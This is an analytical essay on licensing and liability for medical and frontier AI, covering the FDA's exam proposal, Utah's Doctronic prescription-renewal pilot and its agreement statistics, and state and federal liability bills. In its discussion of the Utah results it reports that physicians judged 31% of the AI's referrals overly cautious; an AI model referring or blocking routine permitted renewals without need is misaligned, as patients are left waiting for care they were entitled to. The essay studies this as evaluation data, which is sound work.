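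Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, makes a more general version of this argument. Licensing bodies could once treat competent-looking work as a sign of competence, because it was hard to produce without skill. AI has made such work easy to produce without that skill. Lovén would consider credentials for specific ways of working with AI, and compares them to the separate ratings pilots need for different types of aircraft.

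The USMLE requirement would also exclude few leading models. The Digital Health Insights article *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that an early version of ChatGPT had reached a passing score by 2023, and models have improved greatly since. The test could still keep out the worst models, but it would do little to identify the safest of the rest.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on its own exam-based approach. The exam would cover clinical knowledge, analysis, communication, performance across populations, and safety behaviors such as referring a dangerous case to a human. The agency would examine the finished product, not "the foundation model standing alone" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This seems wiser than relying on a license for the base model, because instructions and added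 tools can change the answers a patient receives.

### What simulated patients can show

Simulated cases are a harder test than multiple-choice questions. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it also described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, deciding which questions to ask and which tests to order.

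| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The study is strong evidence that the system can work out a diagnosis from information it has to request. The emergency cases matter most for licensing because they make it unlikely that the system's advantage is limited to rare diseases. However, the study compares the system with generalists, who in practice would probably call a specialist if they could not solve one of the journal's cases.

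A simulated patient also gives up information more easily than a real one. Real patients forget which medications they take, leave out embarrassing facts and misunderstand questions. A diagnosis score does not measure whether patients follow the advice or recover. A certificate based on this study could reasonably cover diagnosis from well-described cases, but it should not cover treatment or prescribing.

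For *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. When language models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or other usual methods. Participants often left out important details and sometimes ignored good suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions, but an examiner would have to test them with real users to find out.

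This is why the supervised period matters more than the exam. The period also needs to be long. If clinicians reviewed 300 cases and found no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A service with 100,000 visits a year might then make 1,000 serious errors a year. To show the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the clinicians would need to review about 3,000 cases and find no serious error.

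### One error across every patient

Physicians make different mistakes from one another, whereas a model can repeat the same mistake with every patient. Suppose 1,000 doctors have 1,000 patients each, and each doctor has a 1% chance of wrongly believing that a certain pair of drugs is safe. About 10 doctors will be wrong, which puts about 10,000 patients at risk. Now suppose one model treats all one million patients and also has a 1% chance of being wrong about this pair. The expected number of patients at risk is still 10,000, but most likely it will be zero, and otherwise it will be a million. Across 100 such pairs of drugs, the model has about a 63% chance of being wrong about at least one. (Real models are less uniform than this, since their answers can vary with a patient's wording.)

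Malpractice insurance designed for one doctor is a poor fit for an AI error that harms many patients. The Cicero Institute's bill suggests coverage of $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total, though it directs the state to consider the number of patients. If the same error caused 100 patients to lose $300,000 each, their losses would total $30 million, and a $3 million policy would cover 10% of them.

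When a model repeats an error, investigators can spot the pattern across thousands of records more easily than in one doctor's files, and the developer can correct the error for every patient at once. But the correction may introduce new errors, so somebody has to test it. The plan from Bressman and colleagues includes an annual retest, which is more than physicians face, but a model might change many times between tests.

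Rittenberg and colleagues think a central body will probably still have to assess each model's potential for harm before anyone uses it. The possibility of a simultaneous error is a good reason to agree, because complaints arrive only after patients have been hurt. The editorial also questions whether a licensing system can develop enough expertise in AI. State boards have begun to prepare through their federation, which set up a group in May 2026 to draft recommendations, according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026).

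A board would also find it harder to suspend a widely used AI than a single doctor. A suspended doctor's patients can usually find another doctor, but Bergman's rural clinic would have nobody else. The Cicero bill requires each company to have a plan for moving patients' records to a new custodian within 72 hours if it loses its license, but the patients would still need someone to treat them.

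## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs a medical chatbot that has helped renew prescriptions in Utah since the winter of 2025–26. A patient who has run out of blood pressure pills can ask it for more instead of waiting for an appointment. Whereas the FDA and Britain's transport ministry want evidence before they let a product onto the market, Utah gave Doctronic a regulatory waiver first and is using the trial to find out whether the AI deserves it. To limit the risk, the state requires a physician to approve every renewal in the first phase.

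### The 2024 law and the waiver

In 2024 the Utah legislature passed SB 149, which created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and told it to run a waiver program. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the office can suspend particular rules for a limited time so that a company in any industry can test an AI product. The office then reports what it learns to the legislature. Zach Boyd, the office's director, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the program is for products without a "good regulatory pathway" under current law.

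*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms with Utah. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The trial began that December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and the state announced it in January.

An AI that authorizes prescriptions would normally break Utah's rules against practicing without a license. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce those rules against Doctronic's renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. It relaxed some telehealth rules as well, including the duty to give patients their medical records. None of this relief applies to Doctronic's other services.

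The waiver lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Either side can end it at any time and for any reason, so the state does not have to prove that Doctronic did anything wrong. DHS has much less freedom to withdraw protection under the SAFETY Act.

Utah cannot waive federal law, which lets only licensed practitioners order prescription drugs. The FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). As long as a physician approves each renewal, the conflict with federal law is probably small. In the later phases, Doctronic would depend on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

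### Malpractice claims

The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic but does not require the company to carry malpractice insurance. Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Normally the physician who signs a prescription is responsible for mistakes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that the courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility.

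Doctronic's terms of service made patients' position worse by denying that the company could be liable for malpractice and capping each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had enforced the cap, a patient who lost $300,000 might have recovered $200. The state noticed this only after the trial had started. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists updated terms among the changes to the trial. A state that relies on lawsuits to protect patients during a waiver should read the company's customer contract before agreeing to the waiver.

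### How the AI handles a request

The AI first checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the old label or pill bottle. It then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. Next it asks the patient whether the drug is working, what side effects they have noticed, what else they take, and how their health has changed. If everything fits standard guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

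The AI may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances and injectables. The AI must send a case to a physician if the guidelines do not cover it, if the information conflicts, if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for these referrals but does not state them.

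A dispensing record does not contain lab results, hospital notes or new diagnoses. The AI office acknowledges in its memorandum that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the trial covers. The office still decided not to require access to medical records. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so many of the people the trial is meant to help might have no records to share. Pharmacists in Utah can also give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. The office instead proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and that Doctronic write down why patients decline.

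The same memorandum proposed tighter rules for several riskier drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, would come off the list. The AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and painkillers such as ibuprofen before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the patient answered yes to any question, it would have to send the case to a physician. Under this rule, the woman in the invented case, who took a painkiller with her blood thinner, would have been referred to a physician if she had mentioned the painkiller.

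These proposals weaken the office's reasoning about records. The office argued that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, but it wanted current lab results on file for several drugs still on the list.

### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, soon after the prescription goes out |
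| Three | Everyone after that | A sample of 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which Doctronic checks only 10% of cases. That would be a much weaker check than the agreement requires.

To move to phase two, Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one. It must report how often the AI recommends renewal, how often physicians agree, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy without technical problems. In phase two it must also report the share of cases in which patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, and in phase three it adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no passing threshold for any of these measures, so the decision to advance is a matter of judgment. The office has not rushed that decision, since the trial was still in phase one after seven months.

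When a physician and the AI disagree, reviewers rate the risk to the patient on a scale from published medical research. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that all rated disagreements were rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk." Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. However, Doctronic supplied the risk analyses, and patients may not connect a later illness with a prescription renewal. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

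Rare errors would be hard to find in phase three. Suppose Doctronic renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, so about ten patients a month received a dangerous renewal. Physicians who checked 5% of renewals would review 500 a month, and in about 61% of months they would find none of the dangerous ones. They would catch more if they chose more renewals of riskier drugs.

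### What the 72%, 91% and 97% figures measure

In May 2026 Utah published results from the trial's first five months. Doctronic's own physicians judged the cases. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

| Outcome | Reported share | Out of 1,000 requests |
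| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI recommended renewal | 72% of all requests | 720 |
| The first physician agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
| The first or second physician agreed | 97% of recommended renewals | 698 |
| The AI referred the case to a physician | 28% of all requests | 280 |
| The physician agreed with the referral | 69% of referrals | 193 |
| The physician found the referral overly cautious | 31% of referrals | 87 |

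The 91% figure is the simplest measure of agreement. In the other 9% of recommended renewals, the first physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. The 97% figure is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of the two physicians would have approved.

This method can only raise the score, because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned. If a second physician had reviewed all 720 recommended renewals and independently questioned 9% of them too, both physicians would have approved only about 83%. The 91% figure is therefore better to quote, though it is still uncertain. If the results covered 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the true rate of agreement could be from about 86% to 94%.

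### Whether agreement measures safety

The reviewing physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the physician might approve the same mistaken renewal. In an experiment, Bean and colleagues found that people who consulted chatbots often left out important details. High agreement therefore shows that the AI usually draws the same conclusion as a physician from the same information, but not that the information was complete or that patients did well afterward.

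The reviewers also worked for the company, which has a financial interest in moving to the next phase. Even if they were honest, they were reviewing a decision the AI had already made, and people tend to accept a reasonable suggestion more readily than they would come up with it themselves. A better test would give outside physicians the patients' full records and have them decide without seeing the AI's answer. The state could then follow the patients for several months and compare their hospital visits with those of similar patients who renewed prescriptions the usual way.

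In Doctronic's favor, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, according to the state's slides, so some of the 9% probably reflects ordinary differences between careful physicians. When the AI and the reviewers differed about referrals, the AI tended to be more cautious. Ordinary renewals are also not a very high standard, since a covering clinician may approve a long queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests.

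All the results described above come from Doctronic's own physicians, so the public evidence does not show whether outside reviewers would reach the same conclusions. The state has started an independent review to check the reported data.

Evidence from before the trial does not show how well the AI handles renewals. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that its founders co-wrote. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

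The results could also become outdated. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many referrals too cautious. That could help patients, but the 91% figure would then describe an earlier version of the AI. The office must approve changes to Doctronic's proposal in writing, but the proposal already allows continuous improvement, and the agreement does not require the company to repeat a phase after an update. Mello has warned about this kind of "scope creep," in which a company significantly changes an accepted product with less scrutiny than it first faced.

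### The licensing board's demand

The Utah Medical Licensing Board advises the state on regulating physicians. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision because the prescriber must check for side effects and new drug interactions and consider whether the dose is still right. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

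The state refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care. It also pointed out that the board's role is advisory. The office could change or cancel the trial if the results were poor, and it invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

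The state had the better argument on whether to suspend phase one, because a patient whose renewal needs a physician's approval faces little more risk than a patient using an ordinary telehealth service, if the physicians review the cases properly. But the state did not address the board's larger concern about letting an AI make the decision itself. The board also had good reason to object to being left out. The office later adopted changes to address concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised about particular drugs, and a review by the boards before launch might have caught some of those problems.

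Boyd says the office and the board have since formed a joint working group. The office also has the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, a group of clinicians and other experts who review proposals and help decide what evidence companies must provide. In its slides, the state asked the board for help with about 40 new proposals.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wrote to the board on June 25 to express concern about the trial. It urged the board to press for strong patient safeguards, continued physician oversight, and adherence to established standards of medical practice.

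A suspension would also have harmed patients if the AI helps people stay on their medication. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, though not all of those people had trouble getting a renewal. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track whether patients took their drugs more regularly. After three months, the office, which had decided to measure safety first, had only anecdotes about benefits.

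### Legion, Nolla and August AI

Utah signed a second agreement for AI prescription renewals in mid-March 2026, this one with Legion Health, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Legion's AI can renew a limited set of psychiatric drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. It must immediately refer a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

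Unlike Doctronic, Legion has numerical pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's AI would have failed the first test with either its 91% or the more generous 97%.

A published pass mark is an improvement, because outsiders can check whether the company met it. But if physicians agree with one another only about as often as they agreed with Doctronic's AI, a competent human might fail Legion's test too. A company facing such a test would be tempted to undercount disagreements, for example by asking a second physician whenever the first disagrees with the AI. The state could prevent this by setting the counting rule in advance and having outside physicians do the reviews.

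In October 2026, the state went beyond renewals and approved a trial in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The service starts at $4.99 a month, and physicians review the AI's work in three stages. When an AI renews a prescription, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. Nolla's AI helps make those decisions, so its reviewers need to check the diagnosis as well as the prescription.

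Nolla's trial was one of three new ones. The others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). August AI also has a trial in the program, and Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). The state announced outside evaluators along with the new trials (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Doctronic's first results would have been more convincing if evaluators like these had been involved from the start.

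Doctronic's original 12-month term ran until October 24, 2026. Even with the full extension, its waiver would end by October 2027, and the company would then need a permanent legal basis to keep renewing prescriptions. One option in the state's slides resembles proposals to license AI like physicians: the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency," and the licensing division would handle later misconduct.

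## Legal defenses earned by publishing safety documents

Utah gave makers of mental health chatbots a simpler way to earn some legal protection seven months before it signed its agreement with Doctronic. A company can qualify by writing a safety policy, following it and filing it with the state. No outside clinician has to check the chatbot's answers, and no official has to approve the policy. Texas protects some companies that find problems in their own AI systems, and bills in Congress and Illinois offered much more protection to developers that published the required documents.

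Legislators can quickly set up a legal defense for publishing safety documents, because the documents are cheap to produce and nobody has to agree on a test of model behavior first. But a truthful document can still describe an unsafe model.

### Utah's filed policies

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, took effect on May 7, 2025. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a licensed therapist, if the supplier presents them as able to help with mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe they can. It excludes software that only plays scripted meditations or helps people find a human therapist.

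To use the law's affirmative defense, a supplier must have filed a written policy and must keep records of matters such as the models and training data it used. It must also prove that it was complying with the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation. (The bill's opening summary calls this a rebuttable presumption, but the text of the law puts the burden on the supplier.)

The policy has to describe 15 procedures, including how licensed therapists take part in development and how the supplier responds when a user is in immediate danger. In the one procedure that directly concerns behavior, the supplier must test the chatbot before release and regularly afterward to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This standard is demanding, but the supplier designs, runs and grades the test. The law does not specify the level of risk in ordinary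 therapy or how to measure it. The law also requires regular safety reviews, which the supplier's own staff can carry out.

A supplier that promised monthly tests and skipped one could lose the defense, so it has a reason to follow its policy. But the same rule discourages ambitious promises, because a company that commits to checking 10,000 conversations a month takes a bigger legal risk than one that commits to "regular" checks.

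The protection applies only to claims that the supplier violated two parts of Utah's professional licensing law, which cover unlawful conduct, such as practicing without a license, and unprofessional conduct. It resembles the relief Utah gave Doctronic, but has no time limit and no physician reviewing cases. A user whom the chatbot harmed can still sue for negligence, and the state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation of the law's separate rules on privacy, advertising and disclosure. A filed policy seems a fair requirement for such narrow protection.

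### Texas and problems a company finds itself

HB 149, published as the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other things, it forbids companies to develop or deploy AI meant to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and its defenses apply only in those lawsuits, not to ordinary negligence claims.

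A company escapes liability if it discovers a violation through feedback, by following state guidelines, or through testing, including red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Discovering the violation through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law firm Baker Botts lists compliance with such a framework as a separate defense, but the statute also requires the company to have found the violation through its review.

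In the hypothetical case of the woman who took a painkiller with her blood thinner, the best evidence was the company's own records of known errors. A company that fears such records may decide not to look for errors. Texas removes the fear that these records will lead to state penalties, but leaves them available to injured people who sue.

The defense does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds. A separate provision gives any violator 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general's notice. Read literally, the law would protect a company that found a violation in testing and did not fix it, even after the notice arrived. A court might well reject that reading. A better rule would require a prompt repair and a second test.

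The law also presumes that companies used reasonable care. This presumption probably adds little protection, because most of the law's prohibitions concern what a company intended, not how careful it was.

Neither state's law requires officials to report how often companies use these defenses. In Texas, many disputes could end during the 60-day period, before anyone files a lawsuit. It will therefore be hard to tell whether the defenses lead companies to test more or only help them avoid penalties.

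### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a much more generous bill in June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The immunity would cover ordinary negligence, because these errors include false or incomplete answers that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm.

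In return, the developer must publish two documents before release and keep them available:

- The model card describes the training data, the intended uses, the known limits, how the developer tested the product and how well it performed. It must be at least as rigorous as the cards of other companies in the industry.
- The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question), any guiding document used in training, and the directions given to people who rate the model's answers.

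The developer may remove trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each removal in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of how the product fails and which uses suit it.

A hospital could learn from these documents that nobody had tested a product on children, and an outside researcher could use them to check whether the product follows its instructions. But a specification describes only the behavior the developer intended, and the bill does not take away the immunity just because the product behaves differently.

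The immunity in Lummis's bill does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or non-professional use, and it leaves state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation in place. If the woman in the invented case had asked the chatbot herself, she could sue its maker as usual. If her doctor had asked it and passed on the answer, she could sue only the doctor, unless an exception applied. The bill would displace any state law that gave her a claim against the developer.

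A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. Suppose a developer learns on June 1 that its product miscalculates children's doses, and a child is injured on June 20. Because the deadline has not passed, the parents would have to show that the developer's silence was reckless. A developer that releases a new version every week could also let its documents fall about four versions behind without losing protection.

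The bill was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress did not pass it by then. Like the Healthy Technology Act, it will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill, which dealt with catastrophes, would have given legal protection to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

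The shield covered "critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would not be liable if it had published two documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

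The first document, a safety and security protocol, had to summarize how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, what results would worry it, and how it protects the model from theft. The second was a transparency report that summarized the model's test results. The developer could remove trade secrets and other proprietary information from both. Unlike the RISE Act, SB 3444 did not require the developer to justify what it removed.

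Several clauses weakened these conditions further. The protocol had to explain how the developer would monitor a model after release, but the developer had to follow the protocol only before release. A developer did not have to publish anything for a new model if it could not reasonably foresee a material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The federal evaluation would have brought in outside testers, but the shield did not depend on what they found.

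A larger disaster could also leave a developer owing less. If a careless developer's model helped someone carry out a chemical attack, and each seriously injured victim lost $1 million, the developer could owe $99 million for 99 victims but would owe nothing for 100.

The SAFETY Act also limits liability for catastrophes, but it requires sellers to carry insurance and has DHS review each product. SB 3444 required neither. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested that Illinois require insurance, so that insurers would have to work out how large the risks are (PPC Land, 2026). Nuclear operators already contribute to shared insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

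### OpenAI and Anthropic take sides

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its Global Affairs team, testified for the bill and warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules. A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed the bill. The company's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety plans without shielding them from lawsuits.

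Two law professors also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter in law when an activity is highly dangerous, so protecting everyone who was not reckless set a very low bar. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible." Even Cunningham said in April that the final version was highly unlikely to contain sweeping liability relief.

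In May, OpenAI changed its public position. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to a report by the news outlet Transformer, reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had supported the bill as a step toward common national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for approval.

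OpenAI's published remarks from April fit this explanation, since they do not mention the shield. But SB 3444 itself makes the explanation harder to accept. The bill required publication only as a condition of the shield, so without the shield there would have been almost nothing left to support.

According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on May 22, the last action recorded on the bill.

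### SB 315 and the audit requirement

The proposal Anthropic had backed moved forward as SB 315, which OpenAI also endorsed. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differs from SB 3444 most clearly in what a developer gains by publishing safety documents.

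| | SB 3444 (stalled) | SB 315 (enacted) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a safety plan | Optional, earns a liability shield | Mandatory for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Outside check | None required | Independent audit every year |
| Failure to follow the plan | Loss of the shield, if the failure came before release | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
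| Lawsuits by injured people | Blocked unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Existing rights stay, with no new right to sue |

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as European device makers do with their notified bodies. The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the payment must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see everything the developer removed from its public documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

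The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements and followed its own plan, but not whether the model is safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the law, told Dougherty that an auditor could confirm that a company had done everything in its plan while the model was "still a risky thing to have out in the world." He called the law a huge step forward but also wanted outside evaluators to judge the risks.

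TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, made almost the opposite complaint, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. This objection is weak if a plan promises a specific test before each release, because the auditor can check whether the company ran it. It is stronger when the plan is vague. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives an example of wording from existing plans that no auditor could meaningfully check, "we may also solicit external expert input."

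SB 315 does little to prevent such wording. A plan has to address ten topics, but the law sets no minimum standard for what the company promises on each. Because it fines companies that break their own plans, a careful lawyer would recommend weaker promises, as in Utah. (For a company with $500 million in revenue, though, a first fine could be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.)

The audit may be more useful in court because SB 315 preserves existing legal claims. If an auditor finds that a developer skipped its own tests, an injured person may be able to use the report as evidence of carelessness. SB 3444's shield would have blocked a claim based on carelessness alone.

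OpenAI now describes independent audits as part of a national standard. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists them among the core elements states should adopt, along with published risk assessments and incident reports. The article contains no request for a liability shield.

### When disclosure could justify protection

The best argument for rewarding disclosure is that it is practical for courts and small companies. A judge can find out in an afternoon whether a model card was online on a certain date, whereas a dispute over whether a chatbot was safe enough could take years and require several expert witnesses. A start-up can write a model card without waiting for an examiner. A legislature also avoids committing to a benchmark that may soon be out of date.

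A safety document's publication date is easy to check, but only an investigation can establish whether the document is accurate and whether the company does what it describes, as the PIP breast implant fraud showed.

Even when safety documents are honest, immunity under the RISE Act would not depend on how well the product performs. Suppose two developers sell AI products that each answer a million questions a year from pharmacists about drug combinations. The first developer's model card accurately reports that 2% of the answers are wrong, and the second's accurately reports 0.2%. The first product gives 20,000 wrong answers a year and the second gives 2,000, but both developers would have the same immunity. The first could also point to its card as proof that it had warned everyone, which would make recklessness harder to show.

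Supporters of the bill could reply that pharmacists would have good reason to read the cards and buy the second product, since they would still be liable for their own mistakes. But this argument works only if both developers report results from the same test, and the bill lets each developer choose its own. The card also does not show which answers are wrong.

The argument does not work at all for SB 3444. The victims of a chemical attack did not choose the model that helped the attacker, and they could not have protected themselves by reading its transparency report. Disclosure is a better basis for legal protection when the people who read the document can avoid the risk it describes.

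A legislature could keep most of the advantages of disclosure by making the protection depend on whether the published claims are true of the version in use. If a model card reported an error rate of 0.5%, a tester could ask 2,000 new questions of the same kind. Ten wrong answers would match the claim, but 40 would be far too many to blame on chance, and the protection would end. The legislature would also have to set a maximum error rate, because otherwise a developer could keep its protection by accurately reporting a very high one. An independent party would have to run the test, perhaps one of the licensed private verifiers that other American bills propose.

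## Independent verifiers: California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act

A verifier, which several American bills call an independent verification organization (IVO), is a private body that assesses AI developers or their models. In September 2026 California passed a law to recognize such organizations, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest AI developers hire one. The California bill originally offered developers near-total protection from injury claims, but the final law offers none. The federal bill would protect the verifiers instead of the developers.

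### Regulatory markets

Both measures resemble a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They propose that the government decide which outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice.

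A government might, for example, set a maximum rate of serious crashes for self-driving cars. One private regulator could rely on simulations, while another could send inspectors to ride in the cars. A regulator that found a cheaper way to meet the target would win clients, and one whose clients crashed too often would lose its license.

This works only if the government can measure the outcome for itself. A company will tend to choose the regulator that causes it the least trouble, whether that regulator has a more efficient test or looks less closely. The government would eventually see the difference in crash rates, but it would have no comparable measure for rare disasters or for harm that people never trace to a chatbot. Every company also has to take part, because otherwise a strict regulator's clients could leave and go unregulated.

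### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the bill's text changed between versions. The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep client records. In March its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations," an earlier name for verifiers. The state attorney general would designate these private bodies for three years at a time, and they would certify AI models and applications. If a product held a certificate when it injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have an affirmative defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

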